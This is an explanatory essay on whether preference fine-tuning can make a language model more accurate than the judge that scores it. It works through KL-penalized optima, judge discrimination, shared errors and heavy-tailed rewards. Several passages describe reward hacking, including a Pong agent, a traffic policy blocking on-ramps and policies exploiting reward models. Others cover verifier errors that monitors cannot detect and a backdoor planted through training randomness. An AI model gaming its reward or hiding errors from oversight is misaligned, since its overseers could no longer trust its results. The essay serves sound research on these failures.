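# Can preference fine-tuning elicit behavior better than the reward signal can distinguish?

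## Preference fine-tuning and the argument that the judge sets a ceiling

Preference fine-tuning is a family of methods for training a language model on judgments of its answers. Before it starts, the model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers then give it many prompts, collect judgments of its answers, and adjust it to make the favored kind of answer more likely. The judgments can come from people, other language models, or programs that compare an answer with a known solution. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

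All of these judges make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much those mistakes limit the trained model. Some argue that training can't improve a model beyond what its judge can recognize, because only the judge's scores distinguish good outputs from bad ones during training. Others argue that the model already has a good deal of knowledge before fine-tuning, and that even crude scores may be enough to elicit it. The disagreement matters most for work that people find hard to check, such as long proofs, large programs and research, because the judge is weakest there.

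### How the training works

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities. The *starting model* is the policy before preference fine-tuning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the policy against the reward model's ratings.

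Developers usually collect preferences as comparisons. They sample two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential study on simulated robots and Atari games, used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

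Raters are far too slow to score every answer that training produces, so developers fit a *reward model* to imitate them. This is typically a language model altered to output a single number. The standard recipe comes from Bradley and Terry, who studied paired comparisons in 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ has a score $r(y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

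$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to choose either. The predicted chance of choosing the higher-scored response is 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

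Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, then raises the policy's average score. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the policy close to the training distribution, where the reward model's scores deserve more trust. The problem also has an exact solution, which *Human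 Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the need for a separate reward model by solving that solution for the reward. The result is $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Training widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, with each probability taken relative to the starting model.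 In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, which other models may have written.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs a score for each answer, not comparisons between answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into four steps: sample a group of answers to one prompt, score each answer, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, then make answers with positive results more probable and answers with negative results less probable. If the policy writes eight answers and the judge scores two as 1 (accepted) and six as 0 (rejected), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers get about +1.73 and the rejected ones about −0.58. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

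GRPO scores often come from *checkers*, programs that compare a final answer with a reference or run it, as when unit tests check code or the Lean proof system checks a proof. Lambert treats training on these scores as a separate stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But a checker with gaps raises the same question as a fallible rater, and the update step works the same way wherever the score came from.

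Training with a reward model can introduce errors from both the rater and the model fitted to the rater's judgments. Christiano and colleagues saw the effects of a bad fit when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. It was maximizing the part of the goal that the reward model had captured. Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue more generally in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation are numerically separate, so a rising reward does not establish that quality is rising.

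The *judge* is whatever scores answers in training without certain knowledge of the truth. *True quality* is the standard the designers care about, measured separately from the training reward. The designers have to choose that standard. In an example from *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps is a success if the designer wants correct answers, but a mistaken acceptance if the designer wants valid reasoning.

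### Measuring how well a judge tells answers apart

*Discrimination* is how well a judge's scores separate better answers from worse ones. For a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, Youden's index, $J$, measures discrimination as the true positive rate (the share of right answers the judge accepts) minus the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). A perfect judge has $J=1$, a judge that performs at chance has $J=0$, and a judge with a negative $J$ accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

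Judges that give graded scores need a threshold for acceptance. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and $J$ at each threshold is the curve's height above the diagonal for random guessing. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. For an accept-or-reject judge, the AUC is $(1+J)/2$.

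Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the most familiar measure of a judge, but it can be very misleading. The table shows five hypothetical judges, each marking the same 100 answers, 20 of which are right and 80 wrong.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | J | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Strict | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
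| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Misled | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The judge that rejects everything is correct far more often than the lenient judge, but it provides no training signal because it gives every answer the same score. The strict and lenient judges differ by 24 points in accuracy but have the same $J$. For training, $J$ is more useful than accuracy, and in Rad and colleagues' model its sign alone determines whether training raises or lowers accuracy.

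A judge can get a high AUC over a mix of questions just by scoring answers to easy questions high and answers to hard questions low. This doesn't help when training compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant measure is how well the judge distinguishes better from worse answers within a prompt.

For judges that compare answers, the usual figure is how often they pick the answer that people picked, and 50% is chance. Real figures are not very high:

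- Lambert and Calandra put the best accuracy of reward models on held-out preferences at 60–75%.
- *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that its reward model's labels matched the human majority in 71.4% of cases.
- In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), the weakest quarter of the language-model judges averaged 0.50, the same as coin flips, and the strongest quarter 0.67.
- People do not agree with each other much more than that. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, put agreement between the company's labelers at around 70–80% in his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

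*Opening LLM Judges* also found that a small trained probe could raise the weakest quarter from 0.50 to 0.65 without changing the judges' weights. So a judge can contain information that its final verdict leaves out, and training on the verdict loses that information.

None of these numbers measures agreement with the truth. Some of the shortfall exists because people have different tastes, and a reward model that matched its raters perfectly would still miss every error they miss.

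### Four meanings of "better than the signal can distinguish"

The claim that a trained model surpasses its judge can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

- The policy does the task better than the judge could. A diner who cannot cook can still train a cook.
- The policy is right more often than the judge's verdicts are. The judge labels 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, say, and the model trained on those labels answers 80% correctly.
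- The policy's answers are better than any answer in the training data. This is clearest for DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Where the policy keeps generating fresh answers, the data improve along with it.
- The policy improves in respects that the judge scores as equal. The judge gives the same mark to a sound proof and to one with a hidden gap, and the policy comes to write more sound proofs anyway.

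Nobody seriously disputes that a policy can outperform its judge at the task itself. Christiano and colleagues studied tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but not demonstrate it. Their standard example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like the behavior they wanted. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Controlling the robot's joints by hand to make it flip would be very hard, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip. Meta similarly claimed that Llama 2 could write better than its human annotators.

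The backflip does not bear on the other three meanings, because the raters could see whether the robot had flipped. Training found a behavior that they could not have produced themselves but recognized.

In the same study, a policy trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better on the simulated robotics tasks than one trained on the true reward. A program had generated those comparisons from the true reward without errors, so they ranked behavior exactly as the true reward did, and the result doesn't show a learner outperforming its signal. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behavior that usually leads up to success.

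### Is evaluation easier than generation?

If judges need only recognize good work, it matters a lot how much easier that is than producing it. Leike argues in his essay that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of domains. For example, spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Wei makes a similar argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He notes that a finished Sudoku grid is trivial to check, and that almost anyone can try out a website on the scale of Instagram, though building one takes a team years.

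Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also notes that markets where buyers cannot evaluate the products, such as the market for nutritional supplements, fill up with poor ones.

Computer science also gives only limited support to the general claim that checking is easier than solving. Leike cites the widespread belief that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. But NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Everyday examples may reflect a similar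 selection effect, since people tend to delegate work, sell goods and hold contests when they can evaluate the results.

To my mind a more serious difficulty for training is that the answers do not arrive at random.

 

A judge's false positive rate depends on which wrong answers it is given, and training makes the policy produce more of whatever the judge accepts. The rate measured on the starting model's mistakes can therefore be far lower than the rate on the mistakes that remain after training. Leike concedes a similar point, that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In his example, a saboteur plants a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss the flaw.

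Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute press this objection hardest in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI safety research done by AI systems. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Physicists in the 19th century, for instance, widely accepted a light-carrying ether that did not exist. On such tasks, approval does not reliably indicate correctness, and optimizing for it concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

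Both sides can be right about different tasks. Even where Leike's principle holds, it only sets the limit at what the judge can recognize. That limit may be well above what the judge can do, but the principle gives no reason to think that a policy can exceed it.

### The ceiling argument

The argument that it cannot go further is short:

1. During training, the policy learns about quality only through the reward.
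2. Answers that the judge cannot tell apart earn the same reward.
3. So nothing in training favors the better of those answers.

"Cannot tell apart" has to mean that the judge picks each answer equally often over many verdicts, which is a much stronger condition than making frequent mistakes. If raters pick the better of two answers only 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of their choices still scores the better answer higher, by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

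On that reading, the argument holds for two answers to a single prompt. GRPO assigns the same advantage to equally scored answers in a group. The exact solution of the KL-penalized problem multiplies the starting model's probabilities for two equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. The word "only" in the first premise is open to dispute, and so is the generalization from one prompt to everything the model does.

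In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that relying on raters who judge an action without seeing its consequences usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the raters underappreciate. If raters score a better strategy lower than a worse one, rather than equally, training pushes the agent away from it. Silver and Sutton propose using rewards from the environment instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured strength for a new material. They cite AlphaProof, which started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

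*CAPE* (2025) also describes a "structural ceiling" on preference methods, arguing partly that better models and more data cannot reduce the variance in human judgment. This argument is weaker because more data average out random disagreement, even though they do not make raters agree. Biases that raters share are the bigger problem because averaging does not remove them.

Leike's position is harder to classify, and his optimism about evaluation doesn't imply that he expects models to outperform their judges. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said he expected RLHF to start failing around the point where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably, and he proposed using AI assistants to help the evaluators. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he discussed experiments in which large models learned from the labels of small ones. The large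 models did barely better than the small ones on reward modeling, which he took as "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale", with the caveat that people are not small models. By January 2026, when he was at Anthropic, he was more optimistic about alignment overall. But in *Alignment is not solved* he reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, and he expected many current methods to work differently once people can no longer understand what models do.

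Those who doubt the ceiling have three main replies. First, if the judge's errors are random, they can cancel out over many examples, so the policy can be right more often than the labels it was trained on. Second, learning generalizes across prompts, so what the policy learns where the judge is reliable may improve its answers where the judge is not. Bowkis and colleagues count this generalization among the leading hopes but warn that nobody can measure it directly on the tasks that matter most. Third, if the starting model already favors the better of two answers that the judge scores the same, it may supply the information missing from the judge's scores.

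## Theory: how the starting model and the reward combine under a KL penalty

A starting model can supply some of the information missing from the judge's scores. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective lets us calculate how much it supplies, when a policy will be right more often than its judge, and when the penalty stops protecting the policy.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt. The KL term is an average over the policy's own answers, so the whole objective is one average:

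$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The policy is trained to maximize each answer's reward minus $\beta$ times the increase in that answer's log probability relative to the starting model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually spread this penalty over the answer's tokens and add the reward at the end.

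To see why the solution given earlier is the best policy, write it with its scaling constant as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward, as DPO does, gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for the reward, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel and the objective becomes

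$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this argument.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, and an intermediate step helps explain why it holds. At the optimum, reward minus $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the same for every answer. If this quantity were higher for one answer than for another, shifting probability toward the higher one would raise the objective.

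The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one, but neither assumption is quite true of real language models.

### Answers that the judge scores equally

Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

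*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If the reward ranks a worse sample above a better one, training shifts the odds toward the worse one. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a model writes a sound proof four times as often as one with a hidden gap, and the judge gives both full marks. After training, it will still write the sound proof four times as often, though both proofs may become much more common at the expense of answers the judge marks down.

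Lowering $\beta$ doesn't change those odds, so a correct but unusual solution stays rare relative to a correct and common one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat this as a defect because they want models to produce a variety of good solutions. They fix it by raising the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives.

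When the judge scores two answers equally, the policy keeps the starting model's preference between them. The policy can therefore favor the better answer even though the judge could never have taught it to, which counts against the ceiling argument. But if the starting model favors the worse answer, the policy keeps that preference too.

With a judge that only accepts or rejects, and always gives the same answer the same verdict, we can calculate where this leads. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy gives only accepted answers, in the starting model's proportions. If the starting model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the policy's final accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right:

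$$\frac{a\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{a\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates on the starting model's answers. The strict and lenient judges in the earlier table both had $J=0.5$. With a starting accuracy of 20%, the strict judge takes the policy to 73% and the lenient one only to 35%. The strict judge even does slightly better than the careful judge, which had $J=0.8$ but takes the policy to 69%, because it accepts more wrong answers.

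Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study a procedure with the same end point: draw answers from the starting model until the verifier accepts one. Their result implies a gain in accuracy of $a(1-a)J/q$, where $q$ is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. They also examine what happens as they relax the limit on how far the output may depart from the starting model. Eventually quality stops changing, and relaxing the limit further does nothing. This is a real ceiling, but the starting model and the judge set it together. (Rad and colleagues' more optimistic result, that any positive $J$ is enough, applies to judges that make fresh random errors at every verdict.)

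### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior. To calculate a posterior, one multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one. Here, the starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ corresponds to the probability of the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior.

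In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $e^{r}$ is that probability, and the optimal policy is the starting model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

On this reading, the penalty is useful even when the reward is flawless. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. They argue that developers usually want a model that still produces varied text and expresses uncertainty.

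The size of $\beta$ determines how much weight the evidence gets. In the terms of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty means a modest update, and a very weak one means treating the observation as absolute truth. If a judge picks one of two answers and is right with probability $q$, its verdict should multiply the odds of the answer it picks by $q/(1-q)$, so $\beta$ should be $1/\log(q/(1-q))$ when the rewards are 1 and 0. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the factor is 3 and $\beta$ is about 0.91. A developer who sets $\beta$ to 0.25 multiplies the odds by 55, which is appropriate for a judge that is right 98% of the time.

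Real reward models don't come with such a convenient scale. With a Bradley-Terry reward and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one answer rather than another by the odds that a rater prefers it. This is sensible only if preference odds are a good guide to the odds of being right. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain the observed growth of average reward during RLHF, which is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

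### How a policy can beat its judge

Suppose every prompt has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the starting model gives the right one 80% of the time. The judge gives one answer a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the right answer gets the 1 on 75% of prompts. The judge's scores for a given prompt never change, and its errors are independent of the model's.

At $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the answer the judge favors by $e$, or about 2.72. On prompts where the judge is right, the odds of a right answer rise from 4 to 1 to 10.9 to 1, a probability of 91.6%. Where the judge is wrong, they fall to about 1.5 to 1, or 59.5%. The gain is smaller than the loss but applies to three times as many prompts, so average accuracy rises to 83.6%.

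| β | Factor on the odds | Accuracy where the judge is right | Accuracy where the judge is wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 91.6% | 59.5% | 83.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 96.7% | 35.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 99.5% | 6.8% | 76.4% |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |

Accuracy is highest when $\beta$ is close to 1. The policy is then more accurate than both the starting model and the judge, even though training adds no information beyond the judge's verdicts. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy matches the judge more closely, until it reproduces all of the judge's mistakes and is 5 points less accurate than the starting model. The average reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who chose $\beta$ by reward alone would pick the least accurate policy.

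The example is optimistic because it assumes the model gives the right answer 80% of the time on *every* prompt, so developers could get every prompt right by taking its most common answer. A more realistic model might give its most common answer 80% of the time on each prompt, with that answer being right on 80% of prompts. Its sampled answers then start at 68% accuracy, and no value of $\beta$ gets them above 75.2%, barely better than the judge. Taking the most common answer without any training would score 80%. A model that is completely certain of every answer, and wrong on a fifth of prompts, stays at 80% for any positive $\beta$. The policy can be usefully more accurate than its judge only if the starting model is uncertain on the right prompts.

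### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

The calculation also assumed that the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The comparison below shows how much this matters. It keeps the starting model's overall accuracy at 80% and the judge's at 75%, and changes only how accurate the starting model is on prompts where the judge is right and on prompts where the judge is wrong. The headings give these two accuracies in that order.

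| β | Judge errs where the model is strong (75%, 95%) | Unrelated errors (80%, 80%) | Partly shared errors (85%, 65%) | Heavily shared errors (95%, 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 85.4% | 82.8% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 81.0% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 75.2% |
| Approaching 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

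With partly shared errors, the largest possible gain falls from 3.6 points to 1.0. With heavily shared errors, even the slightest training does harm. This happens because reward has the most effect where the model is undecided. A slight push changes an answer's probability $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.05 at $p=0.95$ and 0.23 at $p=0.35$. So the model gains little on prompts where the judge is right and loses a lot on prompts where the judge is wrong. In Bayesian terms, the judge's verdict is no longer independent evidence, so multiplying it by the prior counts the same mistake twice.

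A developer cannot tell from a training run which column applies. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a strong version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for verifiers that accept every right answer and some wrong ones. The reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts, not on how many of the accepted answers are right. If some accepted answers were relabeled from right to wrong, the verifier would give the same verdicts, so every prompt, answer, probability and gradient in the training record would be just as likely as before. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot detect the accepted errors.

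By the same reasoning, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers. This includes a KL penalty, which uses only the policy, the starting model and the verifier. Moya and colleagues avoid this limit by having some of the accepted answers audited for correctness. They prove that a correction based on those audits can reduce errors while increasing right answers, but it must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull toward the errors.

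Adding a KL penalty to Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO gives a similar result. A judge with negative $J$ drives accuracy to zero without the penalty, but with it, training settles at an intermediate accuracy that is still below the starting model's. If $J$ is zero, the policy stays at the starting accuracy. Rad and colleagues recommend the penalty for stability but warn against using it as a substitute for a better signal.

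### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A reward with no upper limit may also give a few answers enormous scores by mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, so that the extreme rewards come from error, that policy's average quality ends up no better than the starting model's.

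The constructed policy behaves like the starting model almost always, and very occasionally gives an answer with a very high score. Suppose the starting model's chance of producing an answer with a reward error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time with $t=1{,}000$ raises average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15 nats. A policy that does so 0.01% of the time with $t=100{,}000$ also gains at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0024 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats for either policy.

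The definition of a heavy tail also means that $Z$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so the neat solution derived above doesn't exist.

In this scenario, the policy gets a huge reward without improving, though it may lose very little quality. A small KL divergence limits how far the share of right answers can move. For example, by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change that share by at most 10 percentage points in either direction. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies can also score highly, and that which one training reaches depends on its dynamics. The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as it is with any judge that only accepts or rejects.

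If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. This result depends heavily on independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with positive errors, so selecting harder on the score never gets past mediocre answers.

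They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, so they searched for strings that it overrated. The best one they found was very improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.02. Extreme scores therefore don't seem to have been a practical problem for these models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

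This doesn't explain why optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers quality, as Gao and colleagues found in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is that error and quality are dependent, so whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

### Proxies that work only near the starting model

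*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose rewards. In a traffic simulator, average speed seems a good stand-in for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait forever.

They therefore require only that the proxy reward have a positive correlation, $\rho$, with true quality on the starting model's behavior. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the starting model, they prove that

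$$\text{gain in quality}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in proxy}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's behavior, minus one. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation at a divergence of 1 guarantees a real improvement of at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any real improvement.

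A KL penalty grows much more slowly than a chi-squared penalty as a policy moves far from the starting model. Suppose a policy keeps only a fraction $s$ of the starting model's behavior. The KL divergence is $\log(1/s)$ and the chi-squared divergence is $1/s-1$. When $s$ is one half, these are 0.7 and 1, but when $s$ is one thousandth, they are 6.9 and 999. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a chi-squared penalty is therefore better at keeping a policy where the correlation holds.

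Their RLHF experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one to measure true quality. The starting model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Preventing the drop mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The gains over the starting model were modest, even though each method's penalty strength was chosen to maximize true quality, which real developers can't observe. The experimenters found that a policy could exploit the larger reward model too, so it was an imperfect standard.

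For agents that take many steps, the usual KL penalty on individual actions can fail even when each step looks harmless. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy's choices, but patients' blood glucose went far outside the healthy range. Training with the best KL penalty on individual actions produced a policy no better than the starting one. Penalizing changes in the states the policy reached and the actions it took there worked much better, with results close to those from training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot giving a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as language models take on conversations and tool use.

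### Answers the starting model almost never gives

The correlation guarantee applies only to policies that avoid anything the starting model never does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for behavior that has zero probability under the starting model, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad.

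Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer that starts at zero probability stays there. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the starting model gives every answer a positive probability, the optimal policy does too. Language models usually give every string a positive probability, but it may be far too small to matter.

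Suppose the right answer begins a million times less likely than a wrong one, and its reward is higher by 1. The two become equally likely when $e^{1/\beta}=1{,}000{,}000$, or when $\beta$ is about 0.07. At that setting, every mistaken reward of the same size also multiplies the odds by a million. A penalty strong enough to limit the effect of the judge's mistakes will therefore also keep the policy from adopting a rare right answer, even when the judge scores it correctly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

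High scores are also least reliable for rare answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites work in which Zhang and colleagues trace the harm from optimizing a flawed proxy to the highest-scoring outputs, which the starting model rarely produces.

Finding a rare answer also takes time, because the policy has to produce it before the judge can reward it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the policy is likely to write. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is about ten times longer. Training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore be slower than training with a much less accurate one that has wider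 gaps between its scores. Even in their favorable case, where a reward model leads the policy directly to a good answer, the bound on training time grows in inverse proportion to that answer's starting probability. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the starting model lacked, but the exact optimum only reweights answers that the starting model could already produce.

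### Where real training departs from the optimum

In a neural network, changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues show that this can shift the balance between right answers and accepted errors, even though both earn the same reward. They find two causes. The errors' share can grow if an update that favors right answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over right answers. And the more common the accepted errors already are, the more they contribute to the next update. So training may remove a starting preference for right answers that the exact KL optimum would preserve.

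Without a KL penalty, GRPO changes the odds differently. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several correct answers earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually dominates. Training therefore amplifies the starting model's preference among correct answers and reduces their variety.

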